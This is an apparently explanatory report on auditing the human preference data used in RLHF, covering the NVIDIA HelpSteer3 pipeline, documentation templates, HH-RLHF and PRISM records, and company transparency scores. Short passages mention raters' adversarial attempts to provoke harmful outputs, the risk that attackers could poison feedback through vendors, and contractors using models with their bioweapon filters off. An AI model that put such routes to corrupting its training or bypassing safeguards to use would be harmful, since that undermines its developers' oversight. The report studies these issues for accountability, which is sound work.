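# Auditing and reproducing the human feedback used to train AI systems

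## How human feedback is collected and what checking it involves

Human feedback means people's judgments on a model's answers, which the developer uses to train the model. Developers first train a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude to predict text, using a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent but not yet very useful as an assistant, so they adjust it in a further stage called post-training. The best-known post-training technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly.

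Comparisons suit feedback collection because nobody can write down a formula for a clear explanation or a kind reply. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people also find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

These judgments come from raters, mostly paid workers whom a vendor recruits and manages for the developer. They follow instructions that outsiders rarely see. Checking their work from outside means finding out how they made their choices and whether repeating the exercise would produce the same ones.

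### One preference pair from start to finish

Commercial developers do not publish enough for anyone to trace a single judgment through to a finished model. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, even open models have not come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. The closest substitute is *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from the chip maker NVIDIA, in which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 pairs of answers with raters' verdicts and described most of the steps from verdict to finished model.

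Each pair of replies starts with a prompt. The NVIDIA team took general and scientific questions from WildChat-1M, a collection of about a million chatbot conversations that ends in April 2024. It took programming and non-English questions from ShareGPT, a smaller set that ChatGPT users had volunteered before April 2023. Two different models from a pool of 17 then answered each prompt. If the prompt came from the middle of a conversation, the team had its own pool of models rewrite the earlier replies to keep ChatGPT's text out of the dataset. In those cases, the rater judged the last reply in a partly artificial conversation.

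More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers. The vendor Scale AI managed those who judged the English and programming material, and another vendor, Translated, managed those who judged the other languages. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and work experience as a software engineer to judge programming questions. They read the guidelines and could search the web but not consult a chatbot. For each pair, they chose a point on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or selected "neither response is valid". They had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, and three to five raters judged every pair independently.

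Then the team filtered the labels. Suppose five raters gave +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2. The team would keep the three closest scores (+2, +2 and +1), average them to 1.67, round to 2 and record the second answer as "better". The final label would not show that two of the five raters preferred the first answer. The team discarded a pair if its three closest scores spanned more than 2 points or if any rater had chosen "neither". Wang and colleagues report high agreement between raters, but acknowledge that it partly reflects this filtering.

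What remains is a preference pair: a prompt, two answers and a record of which one raters preferred. A large collection of them, a preference dataset, goes into fitting the reward model, which turns any answer into a single score. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert sets it out, every answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

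P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The chance that A wins depends only on A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72, so A wins with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

Fitting the model means adjusting the scores until the raters' recorded choices become as probable as possible. For each pair the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. In the example the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the program shifts the scores to bring the total down. (Wang and colleagues used a scaled variant of this penalty, which had worked better in the team's earlier research.)

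The same arithmetic applies when someone repeats the labelling. Even if those two scores were exactly right, about 27 raters in 100 would pick B, so a repeat that flips some labels doesn't prove that anything went wrong the first time. A systematic shift is more serious. If 100 new raters gave A 60 votes where the old ones had given it 73, the score gap that fits the votes would shrink from 1.0 to about 0.4.

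In the last step, developers use the reward model to train the main model. Wang and colleagues built their reward models on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with public weights, and then used them to train another copy of Llama. That copy wrote several answers to a prompt, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of the others. The score on Arena Hard, a test of 500 difficult user questions, rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model fitted to the English and programming labels, but only to 69.8 with one fitted to the labels in other languages. The starting model and the algorithm were identical, so the gap came from the feedback and the prompts that accompanied it.

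Wang and colleagues also found that raters working through Scale AI tended to express strong preferences, with scores near −2 or +2, while Translated's raters stayed close to the middle. The team offers two possible explanations but cannot separate them. One is a platform effect, a difference that comes from how a vendor recruits, trains or pays its raters and has nothing to do with the answers. The other is that the prompts in other languages were easier, so the answers differed less in quality.

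A commercial project follows the same outline, but more of the data and models are replaced along the way. Lambert describes a small contract, worth around $500,000, that runs for six weeks with a delivery every week. The developer uses the first deliveries to calibrate the instructions and expects to throw much of that data away. The answers usually come from the developer's own latest model family, since feedback on a closely related model works best in training. This makes the feedback harder for an outsider to check, because the unreleased versions that wrote the answers may never be available again and contract terms often forbid publishing the data.

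Raters may also know little about the models they judge. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* (2026) describes contractors for the vendor Snorkel who compared code from two models to improve Anthropic's programming tool. They did not know which versions they were judging, so they could not have linked their choices to a product on sale.

### Other forms of feedback

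Raters can also score answers one at a time, for example from 1 to 5, instead of comparing them. The developer can then build pairs by matching the top-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one. Developers also choose the rating scale. An early Anthropic project compared answers on an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer in every pair. The project then reduced each rating to a win or loss for training.

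In a written correction, the rater rewrites a flawed answer or explains what is wrong with it. Written corrections carry more information than any numerical score but cost more to collect. Lambert's *Lecture 8* includes them among the richer signals that developers do not often use extensively.

For specialist subjects, a developer may hire experts and give them a grading rubric, a list of criteria to score one by one. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with three psychiatrists, who each used eight safety and quality factors to score 360 chatbot answers to invented mental-health messages.

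Users give feedback too, by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down or by picking one of two answers on the screen. Lambert notes that companies sometimes train directly on these clicks and sometimes only use them to compare models. An outsider cannot tell from the button alone how the clicks will be used.

AI feedback uses a model instead of a person to make the judgments. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2023, uses GPT-4's judgments where older datasets used human raters' choices. Using GPT-4 is cheap and avoids careless raters. But Wang and colleagues object that it limits the data's quality to GPT-4's own accuracy, which is 86% on one benchmark of such judgments, and that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers.

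The balance between human and AI feedback in the newest models is not public, but developers still use human raters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company engages workers through outside platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Only preference selection is clearly feedback in the sense used here, since the other two may serve to test a model without training it. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* adds that reviewers judge several answers to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) lists "human-preference data" among its post-training material, and Google (2026) used the same phrase in a training summary for the European Union, but neither document gives further detail.

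OpenAI discloses even less. The data and training section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers filtering and reinforcement learning but does not mention raters. The company's EU filing, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), has two sentences on the subject. They state that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of office work. Neither document specifies whether those professionals compared answers, corrected them or wrote them from scratch.

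### Four kinds of check

The easiest way for an outsider to test the NVIDIA labels is to inspect the guidelines, the screening rules for raters, and the raw labels before filtering. This can show whether the team did what it described, but not what other raters would have chosen.

To do that, the outsider needs to re-label the data, which means having new raters judge the same pairs under the same instructions. This is feasible because the NVIDIA pairs and guidelines are public, although nobody outside Scale AI can fully copy how it trains and removes raters.

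Re-collection means repeating the whole process with new prompts, answers and raters to test whether the finding holds beyond one set of pairs.

Finally, the outsider can retrain a model on the original or the repeated labels and compare how it behaves. This mainly requires money and hardware if the weights are public and the method is published. Outsiders can't do this with a closed commercial model, which is why Lambert describes the link between feedback data and model behaviour as largely unaudited.

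A dataset can pass one of these checks and fail another. The psychiatric study has excellent records, including a shared rubric, qualified raters and public data. Yet Jafari and colleagues found agreement between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. Agreement was worst for answers about suicide and self-harm. On some factors, two psychiatrists' average scores differed by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach: one put safety first, another focused on keeping the patient engaged, and the third attended to culture. Careless scoring therefore does not explain the disagreement, and replacing one of the three psychiatrists could change the average score considerably.

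A dataset with no documentation would fail an inspection but could still pass re-labelling easily if one answer in each pair is plainly better. The NVIDIA labels might pass re-labelling but fail re-collection, because people now ask chatbots different things than they did in 2023 and stronger models have replaced those of August 2024. That failure would mean that the original raters' verdicts had gone out of date sooner than a user of the dataset might assume, not that the raters were at fault.

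Consistent labels can still be bad, because careful raters will all follow the same flawed instructions. NVIDIA told its raters to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an accepted style, as well as whether it worked. Wang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the programming labels alone and tried it on JudgeBench, a test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones in general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. On the programming questions it was right 54.8% of the time, little better than chance, while a reward model trained on the science labels was right 66.7% of the time. The team suspects the cause was the attention to style, which is sensible when the goal is readable software but a handicap in spotting bugs. Re-labelling under the same instructions would have reproduced the problem.

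High agreement among raters did not prevent a reward model from favoring longer answers over better ones. The reward model trained on the English and programming labels picked the right answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. Raters had agreed slightly less on the labels for other languages, yet the accuracy of the reward model trained on those labels fell much less, from 84.7% to 78.3%.

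### Who does the checking

Academics usually see only what developers choose to publish. That can be a full dataset, as with NVIDIA, or a few lines in a system card. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* relies on a 2025 system card to show that Anthropic used data-labelling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. Loose wording can make such disclosures inconclusive. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, graders marked Google's methods of acquiring data as undisclosed, partly because the words "for example" left it unclear whether the company's list was complete.

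Contracted auditors see what their contract covers. For Anthropic's external evaluators, that is different versions of the model, with no mention of the labels used to train them. Regulators usually start from the summaries that developers file, though some have legal powers to demand more.

Journalists see leaked documents and hear from raters. Business Insider's reporters read Snorkel's project guidelines, and the Tom's Guide article *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* covers a document from the vendor Surge AI that listed sites raters working on Claude could use and more than 50 they had to avoid. Litigants see what the other side must hand over, but a confidentiality order often keeps it from everyone else.

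## Establishing what records exist

The first step in auditing human feedback is to list the records that should exist and find out which of them do. Nobody can repeat a set of judgments without knowing what the raters saw, who they were and what happened to their answers afterwards. A developer can easily record most of this during the work, but outsiders can rarely reconstruct it later.

### What a complete record contains

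The record should begin with the source of the prompts. NVIDIA's team named the two collections it drew on and gave their end dates, which shows that no prompt in the dataset dates from after April 2024. If raters write their own prompts, the record should also include the task they were given, since someone trying to trip up a chatbot asks different things from someone who wants help with a tax form.

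The record should give the exact version of each model that wrote answers, because companies often change the model behind a product name without changing the name. It should also give any standing instructions the model received and the settings that control how random its output is. It should attach these details to each answer, because a single list for the whole dataset doesn't let anyone check whether raters simply liked one model's style.

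The auditor needs every version of the instructions, with dates. Developers often revise instructions early in a project, as in the contract Lambert describes. Suppose raters preferred the longer answer 65% of the time in week one and 50% in week five. An auditor who has only the final instructions can't tell whether the raters changed their standards or the developer told them to stop rewarding length.

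The record should cover where the vendor found the raters, what tests they had to pass, how many people failed, which countries the raters worked from and what they earned. It should also include whether they were paid by the hour or by the task, because raters paid by the task earn more by hurrying. A screenshot of the interface shows details that written instructions tend to leave out, such as whether a rater can declare a tie and how much of a long answer fits on the screen.

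Each label also needs a date and a rater identifier, which can be a random number rather than a name. The file should keep every rater's verdict on an item as well as the final verdict. Without identifiers, the number of raters can be misleading. If five of 100 raters produced 8,000 of the 10,000 labels, the dataset mostly reflects the taste of those five people. Even a random identifier may reveal who a rater is if it is linked to their age, religion and home region, so the makers of a dataset may reasonably reserve some columns for researchers who sign an agreement.

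For each filter, the record should give the rule for dropping or merging labels, the number of items removed, and the labels before filtering. NVIDIA published its rule, and an outsider with the raw labels can reapply it or try a different one.

Finally, the record should list known faults, with the date someone found each one and what the makers did about it. An empty list may only mean that nobody looked for faults.

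### Four templates

Researchers have published several templates for this kind of record. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) borrows its idea from the electronics industry, where a component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Its questionnaire covers everything from why a dataset was created to who will maintain it. It is the best of the four templates for recording whether the makers kept the raw data, what errors they know of and whether older versions will stay available, all of which are easy to forget once the data is released. But the same questions have to suit medical scans as well as chatbot answers, so they cover little of how a rater reached a judgment.

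Bender and Friedman (2018) focused on people in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*. Their template covers whose language the data contains and who labelled it, including age, gender, ethnicity, native language and relevant training. It also covers the variety of a language, because "English" could mean the English of Lagos or of Glasgow. Preference data fits this template a little awkwardly because much of the text was written by a model, which has no age or native language. The questions about the labellers still apply unchanged.

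*CrowdWorkSheets*, by Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), covers labels that depend on who gives them. It asks dataset makers which parts of the task are subjective, what they assumed about their raters and whether some perspectives should count for more than others. It also asks for the exact instructions, the platform, the pay and how individual answers relate to the final label. Answers to this last question would reveal the dissenting raters whom NVIDIA's filter hides.

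*The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) is the closest match to what a re-labeller needs. It was designed for experiments in which people judge the output of text-writing systems, partly so that others could repeat those experiments. Researchers use it to record how they chose the sample of items, what evaluators saw on screen, how they defined each quality being judged, how many points the rating scale had and how they combined the ratings. It also covers agreement, both between evaluators and between the same evaluator's ratings on different occasions.

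None of the four templates requires a dated log of changes to the instructions or the exact model version behind every answer. These records matter much more for preference data than for the datasets the templates' designers had in mind, because a commercial feedback project may change its instructions and models every few weeks. A completed template is also only the makers' own account. An auditor can check it for gaps and contradictions but needs the data to test whether it is true.

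### The records for PRISM and HH-RLHF

Two public datasets show what these records look like in practice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes an academic project that surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom then held conversations with a selection of 21 models. A rater wrote an opening message, up to four models replied, and the rater scored each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". The conversation then continued with the rater's favourite.

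The public release of Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("helpful and harmless") dataset has about 169,000 preference pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how the company collected the data. In some conversations raters asked the model for help, and in others they tried to provoke it into saying something harmful.

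| Field | PRISM | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | Raters wrote them; each conversation has a label for its type | Raters wrote them; separate files for help and harm |
| Models that wrote the answers | Named for every answer | Broad group only; the models were never public |
| Instructions | Published, without a log of revisions | Published, but no pair shows which version applied |
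| Recruitment | Prolific, an online research platform | Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| Pay | £9 an hour | Hourly on Upwork, generally per task on Mechanical Turk |
| Interface | Shown in the paper; slider position stored as 1 to 100 | Shown in the paper; strength of preference missing from the files |
| Dates | Late 2023, with a time for each conversation | Missing from the files |
| Labels per item | One | One |
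| Rater identifiers | Random number, linked to survey answers | Missing from the preference files |
| Filters | Columns flag language, personal details and moderation results | Spot checks of raters' writing; no file of removed items |
| Known faults | Limitations discussed in the paper | Warnings about content and use, but no list of errors |

The PRISM record is close to complete, but a few of its entries are less informative than they appear. One of the 21 models is listed as "command-nightly", a name the company Cohere used for a model it kept updating, so the record does not identify which version a rater was talking to. Each rater also scored only their own conversations, so an outsider would have to collect new labels to find out whether a second person would have agreed with the scores.

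HH-RLHF omits much more. Each row of the preference files has just two fields, the conversation with the chosen answer and the conversation with the rejected one. Nobody can use these files to count the raters, check whether a few of them did most of the work, or test whether their standards changed over time. The files also omit the raters' scores on Anthropic's eight-point scale. Later audits have examined the text of the pairs, but the missing dates and identifiers can't be recovered from it.

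Anthropic left rater identifiers out of the preference files, though it was technically able to publish them. The same release has a separate file of attempts to provoke harmful answers, which includes a number for each rater and a column marking those who came through Upwork.

Auditors also need to read the paper alongside the data. In the conversations meant to provoke harm, Anthropic asked raters to pick the more harmful of two responses, then marked the other one as "chosen" in the released data. A re-labeller who had only the files would naturally ask new raters which response is less harmful. Some people may not give exactly opposite answers to these two questions, especially when both responses are harmless.

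The records for HH-RLHF include the text of both answers and a published account of the task, which is enough to re-label the data but not to study rater drift.

### What leading developers disclose

PRISM was created as a dataset for publication, so it required good records. Companies that sell models have less reason to publish theirs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of what they do publish. It is the third edition of a project based at Stanford, and it includes the company reports on Anthropic and Google cited earlier.

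The Index scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators for its flagship model, for a maximum of 100 points. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public documents. Two team members scored every indicator separately, agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its scores and could reply. Companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 answers, and the average score rose by almost 10 points.

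The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the form. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

The average score for data acquisition, which has 12 indicators, was 31%. IBM got all 12 points, the Israeli company AI21 Labs got 11 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, got seven. Google and Meta got four each, Anthropic three and OpenAI one, while Midjourney, Mistral and xAI got none. Without the top three companies, the average would be 15%. The average is also a poor measure of disclosure about human feedback, because nine of the 12 indicators concern other matters, such as web crawling and licensed text. OpenAI earned its single point for explaining how website owners can block its crawler.

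Three of the indicators directly concern raters. One covers the five largest sources of new human-generated data, such as an in-house team or a named vendor. Another covers the instructions the company gave each source. The last covers the workers' pay, locations and protections. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored zero on all three, as did the three companies with no points for data acquisition. IBM and AI21 got all three points, and Writer got two.

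### Points that are not disclosures

An auditor can learn more from the reasons for a company's transparency points than from the total. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives the company a point for its sources of human-generated data because IBM stated that it acquired no new data of this kind. IBM then received the points for instructions and labour practices automatically, since it had nothing to describe. The graders applied their rules correctly, and IBM's answer is informative if true, but it doesn't show what instructions IBM's raters read or how much they earned.

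IBM's answer also doesn't rule out human feedback in its training. The Index counts a preference dataset already published by someone else as a public dataset, not as new human-generated data. A company could therefore train on 100,000 published human judgments and still give the same answer as IBM. IBM also says it licenses data from Scale, among other companies, but doesn't say what the licence covers. A better lead for an auditor is a technical paper IBM refers to, which names the datasets behind its earlier Granite 3.0 models and links to many of them. Any public preference data would have to be listed there.

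According to Stanford CRFM's *Writer Transparency Report*, Writer said that third parties employed the people concerned and that it did not know their working conditions. This admission earned the company its labour point in the Index. Earlier editions had asked companies for facts that only their suppliers held, so Wan and colleagues now generally give credit to a company that admits the gap and names the supplier. This indicator requires only the admission, and Writer did not name a supplier. An auditor can still infer from its answer that any pay records are probably with a vendor.

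Anthropic had published wellbeing standards for the vendors that supply its raters. Stanford CRFM's graders acknowledged "significant information" about protections but gave Anthropic no point because it had disclosed nothing about pay. Anthropic therefore scored lower on this indicator than a company that knew nothing about either.

Writer's answers also contradict each other. When asked for its sources of new human-generated data, Writer listed filtered web pages and documents from business partners, and the graders gave no point because this left the real sources unclear. Its next answer, about instructions, mentioned hired annotators and medical and legal experts. The list of sources had omitted the human feedback from some of these annotators, who used a rubric to rank model answers for helpfulness, accuracy and fit with what the user wanted, and who received feedback on their early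 work.

The report has another odd figure, 20 million pairs of "alignment data", which Writer describes elsewhere as human preference pairs. That is almost 500 times the size of NVIDIA's dataset. According to Wan and colleagues, Writer put the cost of its model at about $7 million to $8 million, including roughly $1.5 million for research and development. Even if all the research and development money had gone to raters, they would have received 7.5 cents a pair. Perhaps the budget excludes labelling, or perhaps models produced most of the judgments. An auditor should ask how many of the judgments came from people before describing Writer's model as trained on 20 million human choices.

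AI21 is the only one of the three top scorers that explained who its raters are, what they do and what they earn. Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Transparency Report* describes an in-house team in Israel with salaries between $60,000 and $150,000. The team judges answers for bias, toxicity, misinformation, consistency and accuracy, rewrites poor ones and compares new versions of the model with old ones.

The Index gives companies a sample answer for every indicator. AI21's statement about which models wrote the answers that raters compared repeats the sample almost word for word, with its own models' names filled in. The statement may still be accurate, since companies often follow a form's example. But an auditor would want AI21 to confirm it in its own words, particularly because the company's list of the ways it acquires data omits human work.

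The scores on instructions show most clearly how little information a point may represent. The table below lists each score with the records an auditor could put on file.

| Company | Point for instructions | What the company provided |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 | Yes | A summary of what raters consider |
| Writer | Yes | A summary for each type of worker |
| IBM | Yes | A statement that no such data exists |
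| Amazon | No | A statement that it has guidelines |
| Anthropic | No | Instructions from older research, with no sign of whether they still apply |
| Google | No | A general policy of giving workers checked instructions |
| Meta | No | No answer |
| OpenAI | No | No answer |

None of the eight companies supplied the full text of its current instructions. Anthropic received no point from the graders, but it has published more of the actual wording than the companies that did, because its 2022 research papers reproduce some of what its raters read. The graders had good reason not to credit material that may be years out of date, but the old instructions are the right ones for re-labeling HH-RLHF.

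### Reasons for refusing

Companies that refuse to disclose details give different reasons. Anthropic told the Index that it uses its own teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors" but that further details are proprietary. Google declined to name its sources on security grounds, arguing that detailed reporting on training data gives attackers "a roadmap". Stanford CRFM's report on Google records this as an explanation but not a disclosure.

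Google's argument has some force for vendors' names, because someone who wanted to corrupt the feedback could try to get a job with one of them. It is much weaker for pay, working conditions or the number of raters per item, none of which would help anyone reconstruct or poison a dataset. On labour practices, Google pointed to guidelines it developed with the non-profit Partnership on AI, which include paying workers above the local living wage. The guidelines set out what Google wants its projects to do, but don't show what any particular group of raters received.

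According to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, Amazon explained how it uses human feedback, including to train reward models, but not where the feedback comes from. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* and *OpenAI Transparency Report* list all three indicators on human-generated data as "Not disclosed". OpenAI's system card mentions that "human trainers" provide some of the company's data, but this was too vague to earn a point even for the general question of how OpenAI acquires data.

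An auditor should keep these answers apart, because each calls for a different next step. If a company flatly refuses, the auditor may need a contract or a legal power to get the records. If it says a vendor holds them, the auditor can write to the vendor. If it says a question does not apply, the auditor can look for public datasets in its technical papers. If it has not answered, the auditor should ask again. It helps to save a dated copy of every page consulted, since companies revise system cards and dataset descriptions after release.

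Software can do some of the searching, but it was least useful for these records. Wan and colleagues built a search agent on Claude 4, a model from 2025, and compared its findings with their own for the six companies that had not submitted reports. Across all 100 indicators, the agent found extra material on an average of 13 per company. But on the resources that go into a model, including data and labour, it added to the team's findings on at most one indicator per company and missed material on up to eight. The team thinks this is because such facts are deep in a few long documents that have to be read closely. Newer models may well do better.

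### What has changed since 2025

The December 2025 edition is the latest on the Index's website, and the models it scored, including Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, are several generations old. Its 31% figure also can't show a trend, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new that year. The newer system cards and EU filings described earlier suggest that little has changed on human feedback. For example, Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 lists the same three uses for outside workers as its 2025 card for Claude 4.

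Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is the closest thing to an update of the Index. It covers what happens after models are released, so it does not repeat the Index's questions about training data. It reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 organisations. It found that developers had become more open about how people use their models, but had published no research on the risks of worker abuse or on how they source labour.

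A disclosure in August 2026 gave an idea of how much human feedback work the public doesn't see. Anthropic published a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers posed by its own models, which discussed a fault in the safety filters on its human feedback platforms. According to figures from the report cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access to models without those filters through the platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

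That comes to about 400,000 exchanges a day, or some 2,700 per person over the period. The 133 million exchanges did not necessarily each produce a preference label, because most of these people could hold open conversations instead of just rating a fixed set of answers, and some were deliberately testing the safeguards. The number of exchanges that ended in a judgment used for training is still unknown.

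Outsiders learned the scale of this work only because Anthropic chose to report a fault in it. Its account of Claude 4's training data, which dates from the start of the same period, does not give the number of people who did such work. Anthropic evidently has the conversations on file, since it later had one of its models read every message people sent during those eleven months.

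## Checking the instructions raters were given

To judge whether a label is correct, an auditor needs the instructions that were in force when the rater made it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a letter that will frighten a neighbour into moving out. Answer A is a well-written, menacing letter and answer B is a polite refusal. A rater told to put helpfulness first should choose A, and a rater told to put avoiding harm first should choose B. If the rater was told to put helpfulness first and chose A, an auditor who has only the harm-first instructions will wrongly count that label as an error.

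### OpenAI's change of priorities

OpenAI used both of these priorities in one project. It trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with feedback from about 40 raters, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that raters producing training labels had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluation, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the team cared more about those. The team didn't use that order in training because the model would have had to learn when to refuse, and it might have learned to refuse innocent requests too.

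As an exception, the final instructions let raters prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or slightly more harmful if it was much more helpful and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loan applications. Under this rule, an excellent travel plan with one wrong opening time could beat a dull but accurate one, but advice about a drug with a similar error should lose. Careful raters could still disagree about what "slightly" means, and OpenAI told them to use their best judgment.

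The InstructGPT paper reproduces part of the instructions for the final evaluation and links to the full text. For the training labels, it reports the order of priorities but not the wording. Anyone who re-labelled the training data using the published evaluation instructions would apply nearly the opposite standard from the original raters on the hardest prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the instructions "evolved over the course of the project", but they give no dated list of changes. For a while, raters marked whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The team dropped that question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the answer, and asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer contained violent content. As a result, some prompts have no label for some questions, and an auditor who read a blank as "no" would undercount the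 problems.

It is also useful to check instructions for contradictions. In a separate test of toxic language, OpenAI had raters score how plausibly an answer continued the start of a sentence. The instructions first give the scale as 0 to 2, then define it as 1 to 7, and later give 2 as the score for two plausible answers. On the seven-point scale, a 2 means the answer is hardly plausible. Unless the rating screen made the scale clear, a 2 in the data could mean that the rater found the answer plausible or hardly plausible.

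Raters may not notice problems like these. All 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but raters can find an instruction clear and still interpret it differently from one another.

### What Anthropic left to its raters

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more closely checked dataset. If raters really had that freedom, an auditor can't mark one of them wrong for having an unusual idea of what helps.

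In practice Anthropic gave raters a good deal of guidance. A pop-up showed basic instructions, and raters on the helpfulness task also had a linked page with worked examples. Anthropic discussed difficult cases every day with about 30 regular raters on Slack, a workplace chat service. Partway through the project it sent them more advanced suggestions, including one to treat factual errors, or at least confident ones, as harmful.

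That suggestion could change the correct label. A rater trying to provoke bad behaviour might have to pick the more harmful of two replies, one mildly rude and the other confidently giving the wrong boiling point of water. Before the message, most people would probably have picked the rude reply. Afterwards, a rater could follow Anthropic's advice and pick the one with the wrong boiling point. Regular raters produced much of the data, so an auditor would want the Slack history as well as the formal instructions.

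The guidance on checking facts is harder to reconcile. Anthropic's linked page asked raters to fact-check plausible claims and to be suspicious of web links, since the model had no internet access and often invented them. Yet Bai and colleagues write that they did not expect much fact-checking, and that raters often preferred answers with links that didn't work. If an auditor found 100 answers that raters preferred despite invented links, those choices would be errors under the linked page's instructions, but a known weakness of the method given what the team expected.

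For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected preferences about helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each, so raters did not have to decide how much of one to trade for the other. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly recommends policy-specific guidelines and labels for individual rules where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Each label is then easier to check, but someone still has to decide how much weight each kind of label gets in training.

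### Three roles a rater can have

Even a complete set of instructions may leave open whose standard the rater should apply. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three models of the rater's role. Under the extension model, raters try to choose as the designers would. Under the evidence model, they provide the designers with information, such as a fact or what a community thinks. Under the authority model, they decide the matter as representatives of the public, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

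The table applies these roles to an audit, using Coyne's examples. It splits evidence into two rows because facts and opinions need different checks.

| Rater's role | Example | What counts as an error | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | A choice the designers would not make | Compare with the designers' own labels |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dosage correct? | A false answer | Consult references or independent experts |
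| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat a word from a popular song? | A set of answers that misrepresents the community | Compare with a representative survey |
| Authority | Should the chatbot take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | An unfair procedure, such as removing dissenters | Examine the selection of raters and the counting of votes |

Suppose 70 of 100 raters call a song lyric offensive and 30 do not. If their job is to reproduce the designers' judgment, and the designers find the lyric offensive, the dataset contains 30 errors. If their job is to show what the public thinks, and the public also splits 70 to 30, the dataset contains no errors, but recording only "offensive" would be a mistake because it would hide the split. If the raters have the authority to decide the question themselves, the majority may settle it, but the 30 dissenters still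 made no error.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. He classes Anthropic's 2022 project as mainly evidence because it relied on raters' independent judgment. Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers and its raters agreed about 63% of the time. That would mean an error rate of about 37% if the raters were supposed to copy the researchers, but if they were judging independently, it shows only that the two groups often disagreed, not which was right.

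The wording of a question can suggest the role raters are meant to play. "Which best fits company policy?" suggests extension. A question about what most people would find offensive is a way to gather evidence about the public, and one about whether the system should be allowed to produce an answer is closer to a vote. Many real instructions are too vague to classify. Coyne thinks raters told to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may each follow a different standard, which could partly explain low agreement between them. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it and calls for research on how instructions affect raters.

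Raters who give commercial feedback will rarely have authority. Coyne argues that raters can have it only if they are a random or representative group and the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. Raters whom a vendor recruits and screens normally meet neither condition. If a company presents its raters as the voice of the public but removes those who disagree with its staff, it may appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control of it. An auditor can test such a claim by comparing the company's public description with its instructions and its rules for removing raters.

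### Experiments on wording and layout

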